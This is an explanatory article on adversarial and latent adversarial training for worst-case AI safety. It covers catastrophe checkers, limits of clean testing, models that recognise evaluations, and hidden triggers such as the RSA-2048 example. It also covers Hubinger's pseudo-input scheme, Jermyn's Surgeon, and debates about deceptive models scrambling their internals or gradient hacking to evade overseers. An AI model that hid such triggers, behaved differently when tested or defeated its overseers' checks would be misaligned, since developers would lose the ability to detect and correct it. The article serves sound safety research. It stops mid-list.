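# Optimising AI systems for the worst case: adversarial training on internal activations and amplified adversaries

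## Why good average performance does not rule out rare catastrophes

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning systems more reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a process in which developers construct inputs meant to make a model fail and then train the model to handle them. The person, program or second model that looks for the failures is called the adversary. Much of the current work concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, and two lines of research try to give the adversary a better chance of finding their failures. In latent adversarial training (LAT), the adversary changes numbers inside the model while it runs, instead of changing only the model's input. The other approach uses ordinary inputs but gives the adversary more skill, better tools or more computing power.

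Both methods start from the fact that a system's usual behaviour is a poor guide to its worst behaviour. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats safety on ordinary prompts and robustness under deliberate attack as related but separate properties, and scores the drop from the first to the second. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which played at a superhuman level but were still highly vulnerable to an opponent that looked for their weaknesses.

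### Malign and benign failures

Paul Christiano's 2016 post *Learning with catastrophes* defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people will not accept it even once. Its example is a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. A car that does this once in ten million trips could still have an excellent average record, so average performance is the wrong measure for catastrophic failures.

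Two years later Christiano divided failures by their cause. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it can't handle and either behaves erratically or gets exploited by an outside attacker. Such a failure can still do great harm, as when an agent misreads an unfamiliar error message and wipes a company's database. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but works towards an unintended goal, as when an agent skilfully hides its changes from the company's engineers in pursuit of something nobody asked for.

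Christiano wanted to concentrate on malign failures, which systematically favour some other set of goals over human ones. This was partly because they are dangerous even without other hazardous technology, and partly because they seemed more tractable, less likely than benign failures and perhaps avoidable. Benign failures resemble security holes or human incompetence. They can do enormous damage where the stakes are already high, but the damage doesn't systematically favour other goals, and Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate them in the worst case.

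The argument that malign failures are avoidable is that training makes a model competent only in the parts that affect its behaviour on the training data. A malign failure needs competence, so it must use machinery that was already active in training, under conditions that turn this machinery to a different end. An inspector could therefore hope to find this machinery by studying the model on ordinary data. The argument doesn't apply to plain confusion, which needs no competent machinery. Christiano warned that this reasoning is subtle and easy to get wrong.

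The line between the two kinds is not always sharp. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches all strategies for the one that scores best on the prediction. A slightly wrong prediction is an ordinary mistake, but the search then applies the system's full ability to a goal that conflicts with what the person really wants. Christiano hoped that developers could sharpen the line by aiming for corrigible systems, roughly those that stay open to human correction, instead of optimal ones. He described this as highly speculative at the time.

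*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) gives some evidence on whether models' failures are mostly consistent or erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which doesn't (error = bias² + variance). The tasks included science questions, coding and safety questionnaires. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Within one family of models, the larger ones were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the data for the hardest questions were noisy. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

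That is a reason not to assume every failure is malign, but it comes from averages over benchmark questions. A model with a malign failure that appears on one input in a billion would score the same as a model without one. Bias also includes errors that involve no worrying goal, such as always picking the same wrong answer in a science quiz.

### Learning with catastrophes

Christiano's 2016 post defines the worst-case problem formally. An agent acts in an environment over a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the developers can consult an "oracle", a person or system that decides whether a transcript is catastrophic. The oracle can also judge invented transcripts, so training can begin before the agent has acted in the real world. Once the agent is deployed, there is no time to consult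 the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript means the whole method has failed. Christiano therefore rated a method by its probability of catastrophic failure and its total reward if no such failure occurs. The aim is to do as well as the best available policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

The checker should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if A made a catastrophically bad decision and A's observations were plausible enough that people have a right to expect A to handle them. The researcher Rohin Shah, commenting under Christiano's post, explained why the checker has to judge decisions and not just outcomes. Under the model's assumptions, some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. If the checker looked only at outcomes, no policy would pass, because an environment free to do anything could produce a catastrophic outcome regardless of A's actions.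 Shah took judging decisions to mean asking whether the actions would knowably lead to something bad, so a disaster that nobody could have foreseen would not count as catastrophic.

Shah also doubted at first that developers needed an explicit target of this kind, reasoning that even a corrigible agent of low ability would know enough to avoid catastrophes. Another commenter, Wei Dai, replied that without worst-case training, developers might get an agent that looks corrigible in training but turns malign after deployment, and Shah agreed.

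A human may be able to check a weak system, but a powerful one might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human. Christiano therefore wanted the checker to be a team of humans and AI that is more competent than the system being trained.

With unlimited access to such a checker, a developer could in theory solve the problem by running A in every possible environment before each episode. Whenever a transcript was catastrophic, the developer would add it to A's training data with a reward of −1 and restart the search. If A is a competent learner, this process ends, because the number of added transcripts is at most the time A needs to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. But searching every environment is impractical because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of an episode. An environment that makes 100 yes-or-no choices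 can produce 2¹⁰⁰ different sequences, about 10³⁰, and a language model's inputs can vary in far more ways.

### What clean tests can bound

An obvious way to reduce the amount of testing is to run the model on n randomly chosen cases. Suppose it behaves acceptably on all of them. Let p be the probability that the model behaves acceptably on a single use, and assume that uses are independent and that p is the same in testing and afterwards. Assume also a uniform prior, meaning that before the tests every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

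Given p, the probability of n clean tests is pⁿ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1, which gives p the probability density (n+1)pⁿ. The next m uses are all clean with probability pᵐ. Averaging over the possible values of p gives

$$P(\text{no failure in } m \text{ uses}) = \int_0^1 p^m (n+1)p^n \, dp = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1},$$

and so

$$P(\text{at least one failure in } m \text{ uses}) = \frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

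If a system passes a million tests without failing and is then used a billion times, the chance of at least one failure is 10⁹/(10⁶ + 10⁹ + 1), or about 99.9%. If it passes a billion tests and is then used a million times, the chance is about 0.1%. Popular systems are closer to the first case. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, so even at one question per person per week, a billion uses takes less than two weeks.

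Software engineers met the same limit decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) expresses it in running time rather than number of uses. If a program has run for time t₀ without failing, an observer who knows nothing else about it should put its chance of surviving a further time t at t₀/(t₀ + t), which is 50% when t = t₀. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. To establish a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours by testing alone, engineers would have to run the program without failure for 10⁹ hours, which is more than 100,000 years.

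The uniform prior is arguably too pessimistic, since it starts from an expectation that the model fails half the time. A more optimistic prior lowers the failure estimates, but much of the confidence then comes from the prior rather than the tests. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone who needs a median time to failure of 10⁶ hours but will test for only 10³ hours essentially has to believe in the 10⁶ figure before testing starts.

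The calculation also requires tests that resemble later use, which are hard to design for both conventional software and chatbots. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) notes that some failures emerge only once a model is exposed to the full range of what people do with it. The problem is worse if the model can tell tests from deployment, because p may then have one value in tests and another in use, and clean tests provide evidence only about the first. The results also stop being independent evidence, since every test can come out clean for the same reason, that the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, so even a billion clean tests would be compatible with failure on the first day of use.

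Current models can tell tests from real use better than chance. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts from real use and asked which were which. Their measure is roughly the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest did best. The study did not examine whether models raise the question unprompted or act on the answer. However, OpenAI reports that awareness of being in a test has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model remarked so often that it was in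 a test.

Better tests can close part of the gap. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of runs from traditional evaluations as evaluations, often from obvious cues such as exam-style questions, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. When they instead took the openings of real conversations and had a model write the next reply, GPT-5.2 classified only 5.12% of the results as evaluations. However, this method underestimated one misbehaviour of a later model by a factor of 21, and the researchers set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 3 cases in 100,000. A failure that occurs once in a million uses is well below that threshold but would still happen about a thousand times in a billion uses.

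### Searching with an adversary

Random sampling mostly tests cases where nothing goes wrong. Christiano proposed replacing the exhaustive search with an adversary, B, that learns to find catastrophic cases. The agent, A, and B take turns, with B acting as the environment, and B wins if the resulting transcript is catastrophic. Before each real episode, the developers run the following loop.

1. Set a counter to zero.
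2. Let A and B play one game, and have the checker judge the transcript.
3. If it is catastrophic, add it to A's training data with a reward of −1 and to B's with a reward of +1, and return the counter to zero.
4. If it is not, add it to B's data with a reward of −1 and raise the counter by one. Once B has gone N games without a win, move on to the real episode.

This is the basic adversarial training loop, and most of its later variants change who plays B or what B may do. The hope is that if B can't produce a catastrophe, the real environment can't either. Christiano saw serious problems with the loop and thought it could work only in combination with other techniques.

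A later example from Christiano shows how the hope can fail. Suppose that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The 20th then takes 12 days and the 30th about 34 years, so an adversary that spends a thousand times more effort finds only about ten more failures. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so real use will turn up kinds of failure that the adversary never found.

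The doubling is hypothetical, but conventional software shows a similar pattern. Littlewood and Strigini used test data from a command and control system to compare the total testing time with the average time to the next failure. The ratio was about 22 to 1 after 40 failures and repairs, and about 70 to 1 after 130. Testing finds frequent faults first, so later ones take longer to find and affect the average less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Such faults may be tolerable for ordinary reliability, but a rare fault can be catastrophic as easily as a common one.

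Littlewood and Strigini warned that fixing a fault can introduce a new one, and that only a long failure-free run afterwards can restore confidence. If anything, adversarial training makes this worse, because each round can change the model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the failure. Tests the model passed before that round were, strictly speaking, tests of a different model. Training may also converge slowly or not at all, although Christiano thought this less likely to be fatal than the failures an adversary misses. His proposed remedies included a more powerful adversary and one that controls part of the model's internal computation.

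### What is inside the model

A neural network is a model made of many simple connected units arranged in layers. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts these weights. A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through the layers in order, often dozens of them, and each layer performs a calculation with its own weights. Activations are the numbers the network computes along the way. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed while the model answers a question, the activations depend on the text it is processing.

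In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer doesn't replace the list it receives. It computes a change and adds it:

$$h_{\text{after}} = h_{\text{before}} + f(h_{\text{before}}),$$

where h is the list of numbers for one token and f stands for the layer's calculation. The running total is the residual stream. Since each layer works from the total that earlier layers have built up, a change to the residual stream at layer 10 can affect everything from layer 11 onwards. Researchers can also read information out of these numbers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that every model in the study had an internal distinction between evaluation and deployment at some layers.

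The loss measures how far the model's output is from the desired one. For text, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient is how fast the loss would rise for each weight if that weight grew slightly. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this over many examples. An adversary can use the same calculation on activations to find which small change would raise the loss fastest.

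Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. Developers use it, for example, to make chatbots refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past such safeguards, for instance by presenting a request for weapon-building instructions as a scene in a novel. Jailbreaks are useful for experiments because they are easy to collect and the failures they cause are fairly easy to recognise. However, these failures are usually benign under Christiano's division, because the model has served an outside attacker and has not pursued an unintended goal of its own.

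## Making the search for failures easier: descriptions of inputs and control of internal states

The adversary in Christiano's loop succeeds only if it produces a complete situation in which the model fails. Even an adversary with a million times the computing power and a perfect understanding of the model would miss some failures this way. To find them, developers have to change what counts as a successful attack.

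### A trigger that no search can find

Christiano's example of such a failure uses a cryptographic puzzle, RSA-2048. This 617-digit number from a factoring competition is the product of two large primes. Multiplying primes is easy, but recovering them from their product gets much harder as they grow. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a few seconds by hand, but finding 83 and 97 from 8,051 takes much longer. A computer can check proposed factors of RSA-2048 almost instantly, but nobody had found the factors when Christiano chose the example.

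Suppose a model checks every input for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048. It behaves catastrophically if it finds them and behaves well otherwise.

Random guessing won't expose this model, because there are around 10³⁰⁵ primes of the right size. Gradients don't help either, because the model fails only when the product equals RSA-2048 exactly. An input with one wrong digit produces the same good behaviour as an unrelated question, so the adversary can't tell that it is close. If the adversary could read the model's internal calculations, it would learn exactly what kind of input it needs, but it would still have to factor the number. Christiano's loop would run through its N games without a catastrophe, and the developers would deploy the model. Years later somebody might publish the factors, and the model would fail catastrophically when it processed a web page containing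 them.

The puzzle is contrived, but Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) extends it to any condition that is easier to recognise than to produce. One example is a model that misbehaves only when its input comes from the year 2030. If the model relies on many details of that year's news, prices and software, rather than just a date, an adversary would have to invent all of them convincingly.

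For some triggers, nobody knows whether any input could set them off. RSA-2048 certainly has factors, so an adversary can at least prove that a bad input exists. Hubinger contrasted this with a model that waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In 2019 no adversary could have shown that such a proof existed, but one exists now. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced it on 20 November 2026. The proof was produced with Anthropic's AI system Claude and consists of about 17 million lines of code for the proof-checking system Lean. A model with this trigger could have passed every test in the seven years before the announcement.

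### Descriptions in place of inputs

Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task by letting it offer a pseudo-input, a description of a set of inputs, instead of a concrete input. For example, anyone can write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. Nobody can run the model on a description, so the checker has to work out what the model would do if it received such an input. A checker who could follow the RSA-2048 model's internal calculation would find the comparison and the bad behaviour that depends on it. The developers could then penalise the model before the factors became public.

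Christiano set two requirements for this kind of relaxation. It must still be reasonably easy for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and the adversary must be able to easily find a pseudo-input on which the model behaves unacceptably, if one exists. Allowing more kinds of descriptions helps with the second requirement but can make the first impossible to meet. For example, every model fails on "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" by definition, even a model that no real input could corrupt, so the penalty would not distinguish good models from bad ones. Christiano's framework rules out descriptions like this but allows ones like "an input that contains X".

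### From a description to a probability

Hubinger, in research at OpenAI with guidance from Christiano, turned the idea into a training penalty for "unacceptable" behaviour. Honest mistakes and failures to do anything interesting count as acceptable, so the target is closer to malign failures than to failures in general. A model should also be able to behave acceptably without making a hard task much harder.

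Let M be the model and Amp(M) an amplified version of it. In the simplest case, Amp(M) is a human who can consult M while answering questions. The developers use Amp(M) as the adversary by asking it for a pseudo-input on which M is particularly likely to do something unacceptable. They then ask Amp(M) whether M's behaviour on that pseudo-input really is unacceptable, and penalise M if the answer is yes.

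A yes-or-no penalty treats a situation that comes up every day like one that will almost never arise. It also requires someone to draw up rules about which descriptions are fair. Hubinger therefore replaced it with an estimate of the probability of unacceptable behaviour in deployment:

$$P(\text{unacceptable}) \approx \max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha)\cdot P(\text{unacceptable} \mid \alpha).$$

Here α is a description, P(α) is the probability that an input in deployment fits it, and the last factor is the probability that M behaves unacceptably on such an input. The adversary looks for the α with the largest product. Unfair descriptions now do less harm, because if inputs that would turn the model against humanity practically never occur, P(α) for a description of them is close to zero, and so is the penalty.

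The approximation can only err in one direction. For any α, the product is the probability that an input both fits the description and leads to unacceptable behaviour:

$$P(\alpha)\cdot P(\text{unacceptable} \mid \alpha) = P(\alpha \text{ and unacceptable}) \le P(\text{unacceptable}).$$

This is true of every description, so the maximum over descriptions is a lower bound on the real risk. It equals the real risk only if a single description covers all the failures, apart from any with probability zero. A footnote in Hubinger's post gives a stricter condition, that some description must match the unacceptable cases exactly. The inequality shows that an exact match isn't necessary, because a description can include any number of harmless inputs and still cover every failure.

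Suppose a model has three triggers that never occur together. Each appears in one input in a million and causes a failure in half of those inputs, and the model never fails without a trigger. The table shows what four descriptions of inputs would give.

| Description α | P(α) | P(unacceptable given α) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input contains the first trigger | 1 in 1 million | 1/2 | 5 in 10 million |
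| The input contains any of the three triggers | 3 in 1 million | 1/2 | 15 in 10 million |
| Any input | 1 | 15 in 10 million | 15 in 10 million |
| An input on which the model is unacceptable | 15 in 10 million | 1 | 15 in 10 million |

If the adversary can describe only one trigger at a time, the highest estimate is 5 in 10 million, a third of the true figure. Over a billion uses, that means an estimate of 500 expected failures instead of 1,500. With a thousand such triggers, the estimate would be too low by a factor of a thousand. A model with many rare, unrelated failures could therefore be dangerous but receive only a mild penalty.

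The last two descriptions in the table give the right answer, but the adversary doesn't help by proposing them. Given "any input", the estimator (the system that assigns the probabilities) still has to work out how often the model fails across every input it might receive, which was the original problem. Allowing richer descriptions can make the adversary's task trivial, but only by shifting the work to the estimator.

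Hubinger considered dropping the adversary for this reason and asking the estimator directly, but gave two arguments for keeping it. First, developers can make the adversary's output easy to check by choosing which descriptions to allow. Second, the adversary can learn from its reward, which is the probability of failure that the estimator assigns to its descriptions. The adversary could also be a separate theorem prover that proves statements of the form "if α holds, there is an input on which M is unacceptable" and looks for the most probable α. For the RSA-2048 model, α would be the assumption that somebody publishes the factors.

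### What the estimator would have to know

In Hubinger's scheme the estimator is again Amp(M). Asking it for probabilities raises a technical difficulty, because whether a given model fails on a given input is a fixed mathematical fact. An ideal reasoner would assign it a probability of 0 or 1, while a real one may not be able to finish the calculation. Hubinger suggests asking about a bet instead: what is the break-even price of a contract that pays $1 if A and B are both true, with a full refund if B is false? If the price is v, breaking even means

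$$v = P(A \text{ and } B) + v\,(1 - P(B)), \quad\text{so}\quad v = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)} = P(A \mid B).$$

Getting a good answer is harder. Sampling isn't enough, because a million ordinary inputs wouldn't reveal a failure triggered only by the factors of RSA-2048. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on estimates derived from a model's internal mechanism, under rules that forbid, for example, inferring a low average loss from a low loss on 100 random inputs.

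Hubinger also describes a model with no trigger to find. It misbehaves at random, rarely enough to have a fair chance of getting through training. Suppose it behaves well on each use with probability c, faces n cases in training and m in deployment, and succeeds if it passes every training case and then misbehaves at least once. Its chance of success is

$$c^n\,(1 - c^m),$$

which is largest when cᵐ = n/(n + m). The chance of at least one failure in deployment is then 1 − cᵐ = m/(n + m). This is almost the same as the m/(n + m + 1) that follows from clean tests and a uniform prior. No description of inputs narrows the search here, because the input makes no difference. An overseer would have to find the random choice inside the model.

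### The recursion and oversight problems

In this scheme, a model helps to oversee itself, which creates two problems. The recursion problem is that Amp(M) is built from M, so if M behaves unacceptably, Amp(M) might too. The oversight problem is that even a trustworthy Amp(M) still has to detect what is wrong with M and steer training towards an acceptable model.

For the recursion problem, Hubinger expects to need humans in the loop, at least at first. Another suggestion is to build the overseer from an older version of the model that developers already trust. Suppose a model could deceive this overseer only after at least 1,000 further training steps. After 999 steps, the overseer searches the new versions for the point where unacceptable behaviour first appeared. It checks the middle version, then the middle of the half that must contain the change, and so on, for about ten checks in total.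 The developers go back to just before that point and retrain differently.

The method therefore only has to cope with bad models that training could reach from a good one. But it requires knowing how many steps are safe, and nobody has a way to measure that. The quick search also assumes that unacceptable behaviour stays once it has appeared.

The oversight problem divides into four conditions. Suppose the developers will accept up to a one-in-a-billion chance of unacceptable behaviour in deployment.

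1. If the estimator puts the chance below one in a billion, the true chance is below one in a billion.
2. If the true chance is higher, there is a description that would convince the estimator of this.
3. The adversary can find such a description without too much difficulty.
4. Developers can find, without too much difficulty, a good model that the estimator is confident is below the limit.

The first condition is hard to meet because the estimator must be well calibrated. It needs to predict accurately which situations the model M will meet in deployment, and it has to judge situations that it can't sample. Hubinger is somewhat hopeful because a condition that M cannot test should not affect M's behaviour. The estimator therefore needs to consider only conditions that do affect it, and since the estimator is an amplified version of M, it should have all of M's knowledge about those conditions.

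That argument is weakest for a model that has not yet worked out how it would behave. Such a model might be harmless now but become deceptive if it had more time to think or learned something new about its situation. Hubinger calls this suboptimality alignment and lists it as a hard case for the scheme. The model may have no stored trigger to find, so the overseer would have to predict the result of reasoning that the model has not yet done. Another hard case is a model that predicts what the overseer would object to and misbehaves only where it expects no objection.

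The second and third conditions are easier to meet if the estimator starts out suspicious, because it then only has to remain unconvinced that a bad model is good, rather than be sure that it is bad. An adversary can keep it unconvinced by naming any plausible failure that the readable parts of the model don't rule out. But the fourth condition becomes harder to meet, because a good model must now be good in a way that the overseer can verify. An overseer applying this standard would reject a model it couldn't read, even if the model was safe. Hubinger considers the fourth condition the most critical and concludes that the scheme has little chance of working without major advances in transparency, the ability to understand a model's internal workings.

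Christiano illustrated the need for transparency with a thought experiment. Suppose human evolution was part of an alien project to breed mathematicians, and the aliens test humans by giving them problems. The humans solve every one, so the aliens conclude that humans always will. If the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a way to escape.

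Developers could pursue transparency by inspecting the finished model, by rewarding it during training for being easy to understand, or by giving it a structure that separates its parts. Hubinger expects a combination to be necessary. The overseer would need to learn which facts the model relies on, which conditions most affect its decisions, how it would act in situations that nobody can create, and what goal, if any, it pursues. For example, developers might divide a model into a part that represents the world, a part that searches for plans and a part that holds the objective, and then check the objective directly. This approach is attractive, but capable models may well not be divisible in this way.

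### Control of internal states

An adversary can describe an input instead of producing it, or it can control the model's internal state and skip the input altogether. Christiano argued that an adversary with control over internal states should be able to produce any failure that could arise naturally, but should not be able to force a failure every time. If it could, even a perfectly safe model would fail, and training would no longer reward safety. These conditions closely parallel the two requirements on pseudo-inputs.

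Formal verification, which tries to prove that no input makes a system fail, involves a similar trade-off. The most direct proof would list every possible input with its correct behaviour, but that list would be exponentially long. Christiano pointed out that a practical proof method avoids this by considering a larger set of attacks that is easier to reason about as a whole.

For example, suppose a network copies a number x between 0 and 1 into two units, a and b, and computes a − b, which is 0 on every real input. A common way to verify networks tracks only the range of each unit, so it records that a and b both lie between 0 and 1 but not that they are equal. The verifier must then allow for a = 1 and b = 0, and calculates that a − b can be anything from −1 to 1. If the network is safe across that whole range, it is safe on every real input, and the verifier doesn't have to list them.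 But if the network fails at a − b = 1, the verifier reports a failure that no input can cause.

In neural network terms, the state with a = 1 and b = 0 is unreachable because no real input produces it. An adversary that sets activations directly may likewise find failures that no real input could cause, and how to choose fair limits for it is a subject in itself. But the adversary no longer has to solve the puzzle in the input. Christiano added that developers may not need the formal specification that verification normally requires. They could instead extend a catastrophe checker to judge the larger set of attacks, which would provide a kind of statistical evidence rather than a conventional proof.

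Controlling internal states could make the RSA-2048 model's failure much easier to find. The model may have an activation that is 1 if the product of two numbers in the input equals RSA-2048 and 0 if it doesn't, with later layers producing the catastrophic behaviour when they receive a 1. The adversary can set that activation to 1 while the model reads a question about cooking. If the model then behaves catastrophically, the developers have found the failure without factoring RSA-2048. They can then train the model to behave well when the activation is 1, so that it also behaves well if it ever sees the real factors.

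This relies on the model having a convenient switch. A model could obscure the same check by spreading its result over many activations that each look harmless, and telling whether two complicated circuits do the same thing is computationally hard in general. False alarms are also possible, because a safe model may have machinery for predicting what a criminal or a hostile AI would do, and an adversary might cause bad behaviour by feeding those predictions into the model's choice of its own actions.

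### Jermyn's Surgeon

Adam Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) proposed a way to use this kind of control in training. It uses two programs, the Agent (the model being trained) and the Surgeon (the adversary). The Agent processes an input, producing an internal state and an output. The Surgeon receives all three and searches for a change to the state, such as adding 5 to one neuron's activation, that makes the output score badly. Training then adjusts the Agent's weights so that it does better despite the change. Jermyn compared the Surgeon's edits to intrusive thoughts. The Surgeon can make the Agent "think" of hurting people while it reads a harmless input, and training can teach the Agent not to act on such thoughts.

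Jermyn presented this as a form of relaxed adversarial training, the family that also includes pseudo-inputs. Hubinger's overseer must understand the model well enough to reason about what it would do on inputs that nobody can supply, whereas the Surgeon only has to find an edit that raises the loss, and running the rest of the network shows what happens. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, a later experimental paper, uses this advantage to defend against vulnerabilities without requiring knowledge of what they are or inputs that trigger them.

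The Surgeon can also win too easily. For example, if the aim is a language model that never writes the word "kill", the Surgeon can beat any model by pushing the final layer's activations towards that word. Jermyn therefore proposed limiting which layers the Surgeon may edit, how many activations it may change and by how much. This problem is at least easy to notice, because the Agent never improves if the Surgeon always wins.

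However, limiting the size of each edit could prevent the Surgeon from finding the failure it is supposed to find. In the comments on *Latent Adversarial Training*, one reader imagined an Agent with an activation that is very large when the input contains the factors of RSA-2048 and very small otherwise. A Surgeon that can make only small edits can't raise this activation far enough directly. It would have to adjust many earlier activations to produce a large value, and if those activations encode the factors, finding the right adjustments might be as hard as factoring RSA-2048. Jermyn accepted the point. Another reader, Zeyu Qin, doubted in general that changing an internal state selectively is any easier than searching for a bad input. It is clearly easier when the model has a simple, accessible switch, but Qin may be right when the switch is out of reach.

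The Surgeon also brings back a version of the recursion problem. If it were a complicated neural network, it might pursue its own goal and train the Agent to serve that goal while deceiving humans. Jermyn wanted a much simpler program, closer to a fuzzer, which tests software by feeding it many unusual inputs until something breaks. Such a Surgeon might follow the gradient of the loss, or try random changes and keep the most damaging ones. Jermyn suspected that a simple Surgeon could remain effective as Agents grew more complex, but called this an intuition and said the approach would look much less appealing if it were false.

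### Would training scramble the model's internals?

A Surgeon needs to find places where an edit changes the Agent's behaviour. If the Agent's calculations were in effect encrypted, with no readable structure in its internal states, edits would produce noise instead of the hidden bad behaviour. Jermyn thought this unlikely for models that aren't actively deceptive, because researchers had found rich conceptual structure in many kinds of network. Jermyn considered the method hopeless for a model that is already deceptive, so developers would have to use it from the start of training. The hope is that deception begins as a simple detector of whether the model is in training, connected to a switch between good and bad behaviour, and that the Surgeon finds the switch before the model develops something more obscure.

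This assumes that deception develops gradually. Jermyn agreed when a commenter pointed this out, and added that a system assembled from already trained parts might become deceptive more suddenly than one trained from scratch. The commenter suggested letting the Surgeon improve in step with the Agent, which Jermyn thought was a good idea.

Another reader, Jozdien, objected that the training itself might cause the scrambling. The Agent's loss falls whenever the Surgeon's edits do less damage. The Agent can achieve this by becoming safe, but also by arranging its internal calculations so that the Surgeon can't find anything useful to edit. The commenter scasper replied that an Agent could actively do the latter only if it knew its own activations and could manipulate them. That would be gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences its own training, and scasper regarded it as a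 significant challenge for the model. In most kinds of machine learning, the learning problem doesn't represent the model's internals, which are only the means by which the model computes its answers.

This reply deals with deliberate scrambling, but Jozdien asked about models that aren't deceptive. Ordinary training could make a switch harder to find simply because that lowers the loss, without any plan on the model's part. Christiano had raised a similar worry in 2018, that many rounds of training on whatever transparency tools reveal might remove the failures people can understand and leave the others. He advised developers who had any doubts about their methods to treat even one failure found this way as a near miss and seriously rework the project, instead of training the failure away and continuing.

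Jermyn conceded more in the discussion of the post, writing that this kind of training does push the model's internals towards being harder to attack. The outcome, Jermyn wrote, depends on whether training can more easily make them "encrypted" or "actually robust". Jermyn hoped for the robust result, in which the Agent has learned not to act on a thought of killing people.

A commenter pointed out that a model doesn't need anything like real encryption to defeat the Surgeon, because its bad behaviour only has to be slightly beyond what the Surgeon can identify. Training against a weak Surgeon might therefore produce a model that avoids easily found deceptive circuits but is still deceptive. Jermyn agreed that this could happen, but thought that developers could make the Surgeon almost arbitrarily powerful. The difficulty would then be keeping it weak enough for a well-behaved Agent to withstand.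 The commenter was not convinced that a Surgeon could be that powerful and still be small enough for people to understand.

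## How training against perturbed activations works

Jermyn suggested that the Surgeon could follow the gradient of the loss. Later experiments do almost exactly that, with a fixed limit on how far the adversary can move the activations.

### Dividing the network in two

The method treats the network as two parts, split at a chosen layer. The first part, f, covers every layer before the split and turns an input x into activations. The second part, g, turns those activations into an output, so the whole model computes g(f(x)). If a prompt has s tokens and the model keeps d numbers for each one, f(x) is a table of s × d numbers.

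Adversarial training on inputs looks for weights that solve

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i + \delta_i)),\, y_i\big).$$

In LAT, the perturbation comes after f instead of before it. Stephen Casper and colleagues give this objective in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

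The symbols have these meanings:

- θ stands for all the model's weights, in both f and g.
- xᵢ is the i-th training input, and yᵢ is the output the developers want for it.
- L is the loss.
- δᵢ is the perturbation, which the adversary chooses separately for each example.
- ‖δᵢ‖ₚ is the size of the perturbation. Most work on language models uses p = 2, the ordinary length: the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
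- ε is the perturbation bound, the largest size allowed.

The adversary chooses the most damaging perturbation within the bound (the inner "max"), and the developers search for weights that keep the loss low despite that perturbation (the outer "min").

Suppose g computes a score z = 3h₁ + 4h₂ from two activations, and the model behaves well if z is positive. An input that produces h = (2, 1) gets a score of 10. The worst perturbation of length 1 is (−0.6, −0.8), which lowers the score by 5. A perturbation of length 2 in the same direction lowers it to 0, and anything longer can make the model fail. Training can fix this by making g less sensitive or by moving h further from the region where z is not positive. It can also make all the activations larger so that a perturbation of the same length matters less, but this is much less useful.

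Adversarial training on inputs suits images, because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so an adversary working on text has to replace whole tokens and test the result. Activations can change by any amount, which lets the adversary use gradients. Casper and colleagues don't expect real attackers to have access to the activations. They train against these perturbations only as a way to defend against unforeseen failures.

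### One round of training

A typical round has six steps.

1. Run f on a batch of prompts to get their activations.
2. Create a perturbation δ for each prompt, starting from zero or small random numbers.
3. Add δ to the activations, run g, and calculate how the adversary's objective would change with each entry of δ. Move δ a small step in the direction that helps the adversary.
4. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε. Repeat steps 3 and 4, usually about 8 to 16 times.
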